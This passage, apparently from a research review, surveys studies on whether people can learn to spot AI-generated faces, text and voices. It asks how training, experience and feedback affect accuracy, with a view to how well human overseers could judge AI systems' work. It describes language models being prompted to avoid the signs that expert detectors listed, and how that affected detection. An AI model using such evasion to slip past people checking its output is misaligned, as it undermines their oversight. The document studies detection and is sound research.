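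Clare Sutherland, another co-author, similarly said in the University of Aberdeen announcement of the study that as the researchers worked with the images, "we started to get a feel" for which faces looked synthetic. This is an anecdote, and the researchers already knew the theory, but it fits the idea that people learn partly through exposure.

Other features of the design make the comparison with chick sexing less apt. The researchers did not state the rule, but they chose the six attributes, which they already had reason to think useful. The participants only had to find out whether synthetic faces scored higher or lower on each one. Someone who rates a few dozen labelled faces for symmetry can notice that the synthetic ones keep getting high scores, and can then deliberately use symmetry to judge new faces. The whole rule fits in a sentence. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated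 face, according to science* lists the differences for readers: synthetic faces are more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable.

People can often describe what they have learned from labelled examples, as more than half of Chen's generation group did. Dawel's participants had the relevant words in front of them for an hour, so at least some of them could probably say what they had learned. Asking them afterwards whether each attribute suggested a generated or a human face would show how much of the rule they could state, and whether those who could state it were any better at the task.

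It is also unclear how much they gained from finding the rule themselves. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes DISCERN-AI, a training programme in which people learn which features are useful and then practise on examples. Across four experiments with 661 participants in total, untrained people scored below chance on StyleGAN2 faces, and trained people scored above chance. Stating the rule therefore doesn't prevent learning. Testing whether it helps would require giving one group the rule alone, a second the labelled faces alone and a third both, then testing them all on the same images.

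Knowing the rule may not be enough, because the attributes are matters of degree. A reader who learns that synthetic faces are more symmetrical still doesn't know how symmetrical an ordinary face is. Rating a hundred labelled faces could teach people where the two kinds tend to fall on each scale and how to weigh six weak signs against each other, which may be the hardest part of the skill to put into words. The three-face test made judging easier because participants could compare the faces directly instead of relying on memory.

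The choice of attributes also makes the method harder to copy. Labelled practice by itself requires only correct labels, but this version also required the earlier study, in which 610 people rated faces on 14 attributes, to find out what was worth attending to. Teaching overseers to spot flawed work in the same way would require outputs already known to be sound or flawed and some idea of the qualities on which they differ.

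### What the researchers have not yet tested

All the faces in the training came from StyleGAN3. Dawel and colleagues say the signs may be different for other generators, and that they have no evidence yet that updating the training images would solve this. They hope averageness will remain a sign after artifacts disappear, because it results from how generators learn. That is plausible for a generator like StyleGAN, which produces faces without a written description. But someone using a text-to-image system can ask for a crooked nose or an odd expression. Images from newer systems are also harder to detect in general. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das puts accuracy at about 71% for images from early Midjourney models, compared with 54% for recent ones.

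The researchers also don't know how long the improvement lasts, or whether the training works for children or older adults. The question is particularly important for older adults because the University of Florida reported a stronger bias in them. Dawel's team is working on a shorter version of the training and on making the benefits last.

Even if trained judges kept this level of skill, they would make many mistakes where fakes are rare. Suppose they had a d′ of 1.65 when looking at one face at a time, and favoured neither answer. They would catch about 80% of synthetic faces and wrongly flag about 20% of real ones. On the website imagined earlier, with 50 synthetic faces among 1,000 profile pictures, they would catch about 40 fakes and wrongly flag about 190 real people.

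Miller and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that training people to use particular attributes could make them overconfident once generators change and those attributes stop working. The confidence of Dawel's participants matched their accuracy well, but they were tested on faces from the generator they had trained on, so this result doesn't rule out the problem. If a later generator made faces as varied as real ones, trained judges might lose their accuracy but stay confident, and without labels they couldn't easily notice.

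## People who became accurate without a course

Dawel's participants learned from an hour with labelled faces. Other people were already accurate when researchers found them, and their skill could have come from experience, talent or both.

### Editors who work with language models

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes five people who, as a group, rarely fail to recognize a machine-written article. The researchers hired freelancers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, typically 600 to 800 words long. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle. The freelancers labelled each article as human or machine-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their answer.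 They received no feedback on which answers were right.

The study began with five freelancers and a batch of 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers had never used language models or did not use them for writing. On average, they caught 57% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Their d′ was only 0.1, yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. The fifth freelancer edited machine-written text every day and got nearly every article right.

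The researchers then recruited four more people like the fifth, and this panel of "experts" judged four further batches of 60. The machine-written articles in these batches came from:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic;
- GPT-4o, with every sentence then paraphrased;
- o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study;
- o1-pro again, with instructions to sound human ("humanized").

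To write those instructions, the researchers paid the experts to list the signs they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro to avoid those signs.

The table gives each expert's hit rate, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Paraphrased | o1-pro | Humanized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% / 3% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 7% | 90% / 23% | 95% |
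| Expert 2 | 97% / 0% | 80% / 30% | 87% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 87% / 10% | 88% |
| Expert 3 | 87% / 7% | 100% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 0% / 3% | 79% |
| Expert 4 | 90% / 7% | 97% / 13% | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 96% |
| Expert 5 | 93% / 0% | 93% / 7% | 93% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 96% |
| Majority vote | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.7% |

The majority vote got one of the 300 articles wrong, a piece o1-pro wrote about a possible undiscovered planet. Of the automatic detectors the researchers tried, only a commercial program called Pangram did about as well.

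Paraphrasing barely affected the experts' accuracy. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only five of the 30 plain o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Expert 2 relied more than the others on words that AI overuses and did worst on articles by Claude, a model they had never used. But three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles.

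The GPT-4o scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used that batch to choose the panel. They tried out ten more freelancers, all editors or writers who often used language models. Five passed a trial of five articles that most of the original freelancers had misjudged, and four of those then reached the required 90% on the full batch. On the 240 later articles, which played no part in the selection, the five experts averaged 90% individually, down from 95%. Their skill was therefore real, but the study can't be used to estimate how accurate frequent users are in general. The five who failed the short trial may also have been fairly good, since someone who got 70% of such hard articles right would still fail it nearly half the time.

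### The reasons the experts gave

These experts could usually say what they saw, unlike chick sexers in the popular account. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' 1,500 explanations by the signs they mentioned, and many mentioned several.

| Sign | Share of explanations | What suggested a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words, such as "crucial" and "testament" |
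| Sentence structure | 36% | Repeated patterns, such as lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any errors |
| Originality | 24% | No surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15% | Headings and paragraphs that are too uniform |
| Conclusions | 13% | Tidy, optimistic summaries |
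| Formality | 12% | Few contractions or filler words |
| Names and titles | 12% | The same few names again and again |
| Tone | 9% | Steadily neutral or positive |

People mentioned introductions, factual errors and the avoidance of dark topics less often. About 3% of their explanations included something that fitted no category, often an overall impression, such as a sentence having a human "ring" to it.

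Much of this is vocabulary or formula that could go on a checklist. For example, 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained someone called Emily or Sarah, although only Expert 1 noticed. Originality, clarity, tone and natural-sounding quotations are harder to define. An expert can explain that a quotation sounds fake because nobody talks like that, but a reader needs a good sense of how people talk to use this advice.

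The four non-experts also gave reasons, but often bad ones. They took fancy words as a sign of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a human, much like the participants who judged profiles for Jakesch and colleagues. The experts knew which words models overuse and that humans make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

The experts had to write a paragraph about every article, and they may sometimes have sensed the answer first and looked for reasons afterwards. One way to check the reasons is to give them to another judge, and the researchers gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to judge the same articles. The guidebook raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 84% when it had to explain its answers, and from 82% to 84% when it gave only a verdict. Either way, with the guidebook it caught only 3% of the humanized articles. The researchers did not try the guidebook on the four non-experts,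 which would have been a better test of whether people can learn from it.

Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the humanized articles, even though o1-pro had instructions to avoid the signs they had listed. Some of those signs remained, since 42% of the experts' correct explanations for this batch mentioned vocabulary. But the experts also noticed new signs, such as people's titles ("Dr." or "Prof.") appearing more often than in human journalism. They evidently knew more than they had written down in advance, but they could describe at least some of it when they saw an example.

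### Frequent use without better judgement

The editors' success seems hard to reconcile with the Czech feedback experiment, in which frequent users of AI were no more accurate than other people (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, preprint). Participants rated how often they used language models on an eight-point scale from "never" to "every day". Among those who got no feedback, each step up the scale raised the odds of a correct answer by about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% lower to 15% higher.

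This estimate is less precise than it looks, because seven steps separate people who never use language models from those who use them daily. Over the whole scale, the interval runs from about half to 2.6 times the odds of a correct answer. If people who never used AI scored 50%, daily users could have scored as high as 72%. The result is therefore consistent with a useful benefit from experience, but not with a gap as large as the one between 52% and 95% on the first batch of English articles.

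The length of the texts probably explains part of the difference. The Czech readers' 100-word passages had no introductions, conclusions or headings, and rarely enough quotations to compare. Longer texts also contain more instances of every other sign. If each 100 words provided equal, independent evidence, a text seven times as long would multiply d′ by √7, or about 2.6. For the Czech readers without feedback, that would raise d′ only from 0.19 to 0.5, far below the experts' level. The four non-experts also read whole articles and were still guessing.

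Language and prompting may matter too. Many of the signs the experts looked for were English words, and a model's habits in Czech are presumably different. In the Czech experiment, GPT-4o also had 500 words of human writing to imitate. For the English articles, it had little more than a title and subtitle, so it probably used its usual style.

What people use language models for seems especially important. The Czech questionnaire covered how often people used them, but not for what. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts or code can ignore its style, while someone editing its prose has to read every sentence and decide what to change. The editor also usually knows that a machine wrote the draft, so the work resembles labelled practice spread over months. One of the non-experts worked in finance and operations and used language models daily, but not for writing. Another was an author, copywriter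 and English tutor who had never used them. Both cases fit the idea that people need to work closely with machine-written prose to become accurate, though two people are very little evidence.

The studies are also hard to compare because the English panel contained only people who had passed a test, while the Czech sample included anyone who volunteered and paid attention. If one in 20 Czech readers had been 95% accurate, the group's average would have risen by only about two percentage points.

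Loth and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more familiar with fake news were better at saying whether a human or a machine had written a news text (a correlation of 0.35). But nearly all the texts in that experiment were machine-written, so these people could have scored higher just by being more suspicious and answering "machine" more often.

### Talent for judging faces

Researchers choose super-recognizers for their skill with real faces, so any advantage they have with synthetic faces probably doesn't come from experience with AI. Super-recognizers make up 1 to 2% of the population, according to Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*.

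Dunn and colleagues, whose work on averageness helped explain why Dawel's training worked, compared 36 super-recognizers with 89 motivated volunteers. Everyone judged 200 faces of white men and women, half of them real, and rated their confidence in each answer (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*).

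The super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%. The volunteers were also better than average at recognizing faces. Dunn and colleagues also report that super-recognizers beat a more typical sample by 15%. If this means percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, well below chance. The advantage may depend on the images, since Gray and colleagues found that untrained super-recognizers tested on single faces did no better than guessing.

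The volunteers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, while super-recognizers were more often right when they felt sure. Amy Dawel, a co-author, told Gilbert that people are overconfident because they have played with tools such as ChatGPT, whose faces are less realistic than those from the most advanced generators. If she is right, casual experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

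Unlike the super-recognizers, the volunteers did not treat an average-looking face as a sign of a fake, and they often wrongly assumed that older-looking faces were real. Dolan describes the super-recognizers' use of averageness as subconscious. That would make them a better example of wordless intuition than the editors, but a link between averageness and their answers can't show whether they knew they were using it.

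Some of the volunteers outscored super-recognizers. James Dunn, who led the study, suggests that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" with a separate talent. The published effect size gives this some support. If it refers to accuracy, scores within each group typically differed from the group's average by about 12 percentage points, whereas luck alone would produce a spread of about 3.5 points over 200 faces. Some volunteers therefore probably scored well above chance and others well below it.

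In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) looked for an underlying talent. They built a test of 75 pairs, each with a real face and a StyleGAN face, and showed each pair for about a second and a half. After three practice pairs, the test gave no feedback. When 100 of the 250 participants took it again a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.70, so the test measured a fairly stable difference between people.

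Participants also took tests of object recognition, the ability to distinguish similar things of the same kind. These tests used invented objects that no participant had seen before. A second study gave a shorter face test to 250 new participants and added tests of reasoning and vocabulary. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with scores on the face test.

| | First study | Second study |
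|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Face recognition | 0.20 | Not tested |
| General intelligence | Not tested | 0.08 |
| Experience with AI | −0.03 | Not reported |

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. After correcting for measurement error, the researchers estimate that object recognition still explains only 14% to 23%.

Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* lists face recognition among the skills that did not predict success. But the raw correlations with success were nearly the same for face recognition and object recognition. Face recognition stopped predicting success only when a statistical model accounted for the overlap between the two abilities. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the super-recognizers' advantage, which may come partly from a general skill with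 visual detail.

The study used a seven-item questionnaire about familiarity with AI, use of image tools and confidence. It did not train anyone, although in the same announcement Isabel Gauthier expresses surprise that "even technology training did not help". Like the Czech result, the study suggests that ordinary contact with AI is not enough, but it can't show what a course would do.

The researchers also had ChatGPT rate how strongly visual signs, such as skin texture and hair, gave away each face. People with weaker object recognition depended more on whether the signs were obvious, at least when the researchers considered all the signs together. Stronger judges may be better at combining faint signs, or may use signs that ChatGPT did not rate. If so, a checklist would capture only part of what they do.

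These faces came from an older generator. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) later used faces from ChatGPT-4o, mixed with poor-quality webcam photographs of real people. Object recognition was still related to how well people judged the images.

### When pooling judges helps

The average expert on the text panel misjudged about one article in 11, while the majority vote misjudged only one of the 300. Pooling works this well only if people make their mistakes on different items. If the five experts had erred independently, a majority vote would have misjudged about 1.3 articles, close to the actual result. The experts' habits help to explain this. For example, Expert 4 concentrated on how an article flowed, and Expert 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural. When Expert 3 missed every humanized article, the others outvoted Expert 3.

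Dunn and colleagues simulated the same approach with faces. Dolan reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognizers improved accuracy significantly, while combining those of eight volunteers did not improve it.

This is unsurprising given the arithmetic. The table shows how accurate the majority vote of eight people would be if they judged independently, each had the same chance of being right about every face, and a coin toss settled any tie.

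| Accuracy of each judge | Accuracy of eight judges together |
|---|---|
| 57.3%, like the super-recognizers | 66% |
| 50.7%, like the volunteers | 51.5% |
| 42%, like the more typical sample | 33% |

Pooling judgments can't help much when people are close to guessing, and it makes the group less accurate than its members when they share a misleading rule. Real judges often misjudge the same faces, so the changes in accuracy would probably be smaller than these.

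Russell and colleagues suggest teaching every expert the signs that the others use, which would probably make each of them more accurate. But if they all relied on the same list, they might also start making the same mistakes, and a majority vote would then improve accuracy less. The researchers did not test this.

### Experience or prior talent

All of these studies observed people without training them, so they can show that some people have the skill, but not how they got it. The experts on machine-written text took their first test after months or years of working with language models, and nobody knows how they would have scored before. People with a good ear for prose may be more likely to become editors, and the editors who notice machine style most easily may get more work correcting it.

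The experts must have learned some of what they knew, though, such as that GPT-4o overuses "testament" and often names people Emily. They could have learned this by editing machine-written drafts or by reading about the signs. It is unclear whether most people would learn as much from the same work, and how long it would take them.

The evidence for talent is stronger with faces, because the tests that predicted success used real faces or invented objects. But talent and experience may work together. Chow and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were better at recognizing objects learned faster to identify cancerous blood cells. Their own test gave people almost no chance to learn, so it can't show who would benefit most from practice with synthetic faces.

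An experiment with text could separate the effect of exposure from an advantage people already had. Researchers could recruit people who have never worked with machine-written prose and randomly assign them to edit either machine-written or human drafts for several months. Both groups would take the same detection test before and after. The difference in their improvement would measure the effect of exposure, and the first test would show who started with an advantage.

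Anyone who needs skilled judges sooner can select them without knowing how they learned. The researchers found four of their five experts by testing ten experienced freelancers on 60 articles of known origin.

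## Whether the skill lasts and carries over

A test on 60 articles can identify people who are good at telling whether articles of that kind were written by humans or by the language models tested. An employer would also want to know whether those people can judge other material, whether they can judge the next model's output, and how long they will stay accurate. The same questions apply to people who do well on a test just after a training course.

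### From faces to voices

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge both faces and voices. The face task had 20 real portraits from the Flickr collection and 20 synthetic ones from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds. The voice task had 20 recordings of people reading sentences aloud and 20 AI clones of other speakers' voices, and participants could play each clip only once. Before each task, participants studied eight labelled examples and had three practice trials with feedback, but no feedback during the test.

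Participants were right about 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices. Average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. The published regression implies a correlation of only 0.15 between the two d′ scores, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Ivory and colleagues conclude that people may have no general ability to detect synthetic media. They advise courts and police not to assume that an expert on synthetic faces can also judge voices.

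That is sensible advice, but the correlation probably understates how much the two abilities have in common. With only 20 items of each kind, luck alone would give the voice scores a standard deviation of nearly 0.4, even if everyone were equally good. The actual standard deviation was 0.45, so most of the differences between people's voice scores came from luck, which would not correlate with their face scores. A rough correction for luck in both tasks gives a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, with a very wide margin of error. The study is therefore stronger evidence that skill with faces poorly predicts skill with voices than that the two skills are unrelated.

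Confidence carried over much better than skill did. People's average confidence on faces and on voices had a correlation of about 0.81. Confidence was somewhat informative for faces. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 59% of the time. For voices the figure was 48%, slightly below chance. Someone who is justifiably confident about faces will therefore probably be just as confident about voices, even though confidence there is not a sign of accuracy.

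The useful signs also differed. People who said they relied on smooth skin were more accurate with faces, and people who listened for breathing were more accurate with voices. Ivory and colleagues did not train anyone, so they could not test whether a lesson in one medium helps in another, but a lesson on skin texture seems unlikely to help with a recording.

### Passport photographs with and without visible flaws

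Training within one medium can also fail if the signs it teaches disappear. The clearest evidence comes from the two experiments Gray and colleagues cite on morphed passport photographs, each a blend of two people's faces.

Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, tested 80 people with sets of ten faces, half of them morphs. At first, participants knew only that some of the images were digitally manipulated. They then read a short explanation of morphs, with advice to look for a ghostly outline of a second face and for another person's hair over the forehead. Half the participants, chosen at random, also practised on 20 pairs with feedback, while the rest did an unrelated task with letters. Everyone then judged new sets of faces.

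| | Guidance only, before → after | Guidance and practice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Morphs caught | 50% → 71% | 45% → 79% |
| Genuine photographs flagged | 23% → 7% | 27% → 7% |
| d′ | 0.70 → 2.29 | 0.45 → 2.62 |

These gains are larger than any in the experiments with synthetic faces, and false alarms fell sharply. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of manipulation to look for. Practice seems to have added little to the guidance. The practice group improved more, but it had started lower, and the difference of 0.33 between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. Among people who started with above-average scores, those who practised gained no more than those who did not.

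Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, repeated the experiment with 80 new people and better morphs. They used Photoshop to remove the ghostly outlines and stray hair, as they expected a careful criminal to do. They also rewrote the guidance to suit the new images, telling people to look for unusually smooth skin and irregular hair texture.

This time neither group improved. During practice, participants picked the morph in 51% of pairs, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment, and they did no better in the last five pairs (47%) than in the first five (54%). In a second experiment, with single images and no practice, people scored 57% if they had read the guidance and 54% if they had not. That difference was not significant, but 20 people per group may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

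A simple computer model outperformed the human participants on the retouched morphs, so some detectable differences remained. Evidently, either twenty rounds of feedback were too few for people to find them, or the differences were too faint for people to see.

Kramer and colleagues also tried a more realistic version. Students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each person one small photograph and asked whether it was of the student. People accepted the morphs about half the time. They then received the guidance on a sheet they could consult, and correctly identified 64% of the morphs, but they also called 36% of the students' genuine photographs morphs. The d′ of 0.73 was higher than on screen. The researchers suggest that people may have looked for longer, or that having the sheet at hand helped.

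None of this tests whether a trained skill carries over, because the people who judged the retouched morphs had practised on retouched morphs. Someone trained only to spot ghostly outlines would presumably do no better on images without them. Robertson and colleagues had called for a test of carry-over, with training on one set of morphs and testing on another.

### When the generator changes

Chen's face experiment came close to testing transfer, because the lesson used only StyleGAN3 faces and the test also included StyleGAN2 faces. The published averages imply that d′ rose from zero to about 0.5 for StyleGAN2 faces and from about 0.8 to 1.2 for StyleGAN3 faces, so people improved at least as much on the generator that the lesson left out. This is encouraging, but the two generators are closely related, and the experiment had no untrained group.

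*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) describes an experiment with a wider range of generators: three older adversarial face generators, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers catalogued the visible artifacts in each generator's faces and built lessons from the catalogue. Training improved accuracy, and lessons about a specific generator worked better than a general lesson, so at least part of what people learned was specific to a generator. This is a problem in practice because people checking a profile picture usually don't know which generator made it and so can't choose the matching lesson.

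Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions might remain more useful than artifacts when the generator changes, but the Firefly faces in the face-and-voice study are a reason for caution. DISCERN-AI, which the University of Southampton tested on StyleGAN2 faces, teaches people that distinctive faces are more likely to be real and that smooth skin is not a useful sign. Participants rated the synthetic Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), and those who relied on smooth skin did better. Both pieces of advice would have been slightly harmful for those images.

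Other differences between the studies could matter. Ivory and colleagues used faces from several ethnic groups, while Miller's research on these impressions used only White faces. Ivory and colleagues also found no AI hyperrealism, so a course that corrects this bias would have less to correct. People in their study judged 74% of the real faces to be real, but only 43% of the synthetic ones.

Nobody seems to have trained readers on one language model's text and tested them on another's. The task can change quickly between models. In Clark's study, untrained judges beat chance with GPT-2 but not with GPT-3. Among Russell's editors, who had taken no course, Expert 3 did well with Claude and then missed most of the articles by o1-pro. A judge can therefore stay accurate after one change of model and fail after the next, and may get no warning without labelled examples.

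Detection software often has the same weakness. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that several older kinds of detector were nearly perfect on images from a generator they had trained on, but often less than 55% accurate, which is close to guessing, on images from unfamiliar generators. The comparison with people is loose, because software can pick up patterns in the pixels that people can't see.

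### Weeks after the lesson

Most training experiments, including those by Kamali and colleagues and by Gray and colleagues, test people only right after the lesson. Robertson and colleagues asked whether the effect would last in passport officers, who may rarely need the skill and so get little practice.

Two groups tested people some time after training. The advantage from Geissler's illustrated hints had shrunk after two weeks and was still significant in only one of the two experiments. The other group tested DISCERN-AI after 20 days and got better results.

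The full version of DISCERN-AI takes 15 to 20 minutes. It first corrects the impressions that Miller's group had found misleading, such as good proportions. It then teaches signs that people overlook, such as a highly polished image, and finally tells them which supposed signs to ignore. According to a University of Southampton project plan, people also practise by seeing real and synthetic faces in mixed order, guessing which is which and getting feedback. Each block of practice focuses on one feature.

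For the delayed tests in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, participants completed either a shortened version of this training or a control task. Trained participants scored above chance immediately and again 20 days later, while the control group scored below chance. Participants did not expect the later test, so they had no reason to revise for it.

This is the best evidence so far that training can last, though scoring above chance is a modest standard. A group whose accuracy fell from 65% to 55% would still meet it, despite losing two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The training may have lasted partly because it taught one surprising fact, that well-proportioned faces are suspicious. This may be easier to retain than a long list of flaws or a finely adjusted sense of what looks normal.

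None of these delays was longer than three weeks, and both groups used images, so it is unknown how long people trained to recognize machine-written text stay good at it. Over a year or more, forgetting might not be the main problem, because people could remember a lesson perfectly after the generator it described had gone out of use.

### Over a long session

Accuracy can also fall within a session. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, it rose at first, then fell after about 30 texts. People rated each text on two sliders, one for whether a human or a machine had written it and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. Late in a session, they increasingly answered "fake". The researchers blame fatigue and recommend short, focused sessions.

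Their data are weak evidence for any such limit. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements can have been about human writing. That is far too few to show whether people got better or worse at telling the two apart, at the start of a session or at the end.

The evidence for the decline also comes from a small minority of participants. The median participant judged 12 texts, and three-quarters judged no more than 22. Those who judged more than 30 had chosen to continue and may have differed from the rest in patience or skill.

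Other experiments suggest that 30 items is not a general limit. Nightingale and Farid's trained participants stayed about equally accurate over 128 faces, although the constant feedback may have offset their tiredness. Reading also takes more effort than looking at a portrait, so the limit for text could be lower. A fair test would give everyone the same number of texts, half written by humans and half by machines, in random order.

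### What a test of durable skill needs

A study would need several things before anyone could reasonably call its gain durable:

- An untrained group should take every test at the same time as the trained one, including the delayed test. Otherwise, people could improve through repeated testing or something they saw in the news, and the course would get the credit.
- Every test should use new items. Five of the images that Kamali and colleagues used to test analysts after the lesson had appeared in the lesson itself.
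- The delayed test should come weeks or months later, without feedback or a reminder of the signs. The researchers should report how much of the original gain remains, and how many people failed to return.
- Some items should come from a generator that the lesson did not cover, preferably one released afterwards. Others should have the taught signs edited out, as in the retouched morphs.
- Human and machine items should both be numerous enough to score separately. With 20 of each, luck typically moves one person's d′ by about 0.4, and with 100 of each by a little under 0.2.
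- At least one session should last as long as the work the training is meant for.

The DISCERN-AI experiments come closest to testing whether the skill lasts and carries over. They included a control group and a surprise test after 20 days, but all of their synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, which was already several years old.

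## What learning from feedback requires, and whether overseers would have it

Every training experiment described so far relied on someone who knew which items a machine had made. An overseer checking an AI system's work may have nobody to tell them whether their judgements are correct. Psychologists have studied when experience improves people's judgement and when it only makes them more confident. Overseers would meet some of the conditions for improvement but not others.

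### When experience makes intuition reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Gary Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads and needed no other. Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

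To their surprise, they mostly agreed. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, meaning that something in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. For intuition to produce good judgements, the situation has to contain signs that reliably go with the outcome, and the person has to have learned those signs through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The person doesn't have to be able to name the signs.

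For example, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers later built a cue-training course for new nurses around these signs.

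Experience doesn't improve people's judgment if there are no signs to learn from. In a long-running study, experts who forecast political events years ahead did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think such forecasting is impossible.

Expertise can also be uneven within one job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is typical. An overseer who reliably finds errors in an AI system's code might therefore be poor at judging experiments designed by the same system.

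People can't easily tell which of their own intuitions come from skill. Their confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. This is a particular problem when they read fluent, well-organized work that is wrong.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002), the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in judgements that are quite inaccurate.

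His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York doctor with a reputation for recognizing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue and then predicted the disease. His predictions always came true because he was spreading typhoid with his unwashed hands.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define the terms more precisely by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person later has to judge. They imagine a personnel manager who hires people by their scores on a test. The manager's experience could mislead in several ways:

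- The manager never sees how applicants with low scores would have performed, because none of them got the job.
- The pool of applicants changes, and the manager doesn't notice.
- New employees get excellent mentors and do well for that reason, which makes the test look better than it is.
- The manager goes by appearance, which is unrelated to performance.

More experience doesn't necessarily correct such errors. A thousand hires would tell the manager no more about rejected applicants than ten would.

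The same framework suggests fixing this problem by building a kind environment on purpose. Hogarth and Soyer tried this with probability problems that people typically get wrong. After participants watched simulated outcomes one after another, their answers became quite accurate. For overseers, the equivalent would be a practice set that resembles their real work and has trustworthy labels.

### Rules and combinations of features

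Some kinds of learning depend more on quick feedback than others. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of category. People can separate the first kind with a rule they can state, such as "narrow bars are A and wide bars are B". To separate the second, they have to combine several features at once, in a way that is difficult or impossible to put into words. The paper's real-world example of the second kind is deciding whether an x-ray shows a tumour, which takes years to learn and which expert radiologists can only partly describe. Chick sexing would be another example, if the popular account is right.

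One theory is that people have two learning systems. One consciously tests rules, and the other gradually links what people see to how they respond. The second system needs reliable, immediate feedback.

If this is right, a lesson should help people learn rules but do little to help them learn combinations. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested the idea with 58 students, who sorted striped discs by the thickness and tilt of the stripes. All the students got feedback after each of 600 answers, and some also learned the best strategy in advance.

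| | Not told the strategy | Told the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule ("thick and tilted is A") | 65% | 82% |
| Combination ("more thick than tilted is A") | 80% | 80% |

The percentages are for the last 50 discs. The instruction for the combination was true but hard to use because thickness and tilt have no common unit. Each of those groups had only 15 or 16 students, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

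The timing of feedback also seems to matter for learning combinations. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) reports that people learn combinations best when feedback comes half a second after the answer, and much less well when it takes 2.5 seconds or longer. Delays of up to ten seconds don't affect how well people learn rules.

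Other psychologists think a single system could explain such results, because combinations are harder. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) examined the dispute by giving some participants feedback after every answer and others only after every sixth. When the items were rectangles of dots, deferring feedback lowered final accuracy on a combination from 82% to 71%, but hardly affected accuracy on a rule about one feature (85% and 84%). For rules about two features, deferring feedback clearly lowered accuracy when the items were lines, but not when they were rectangles of dots. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither theory easily explains the whole pattern.

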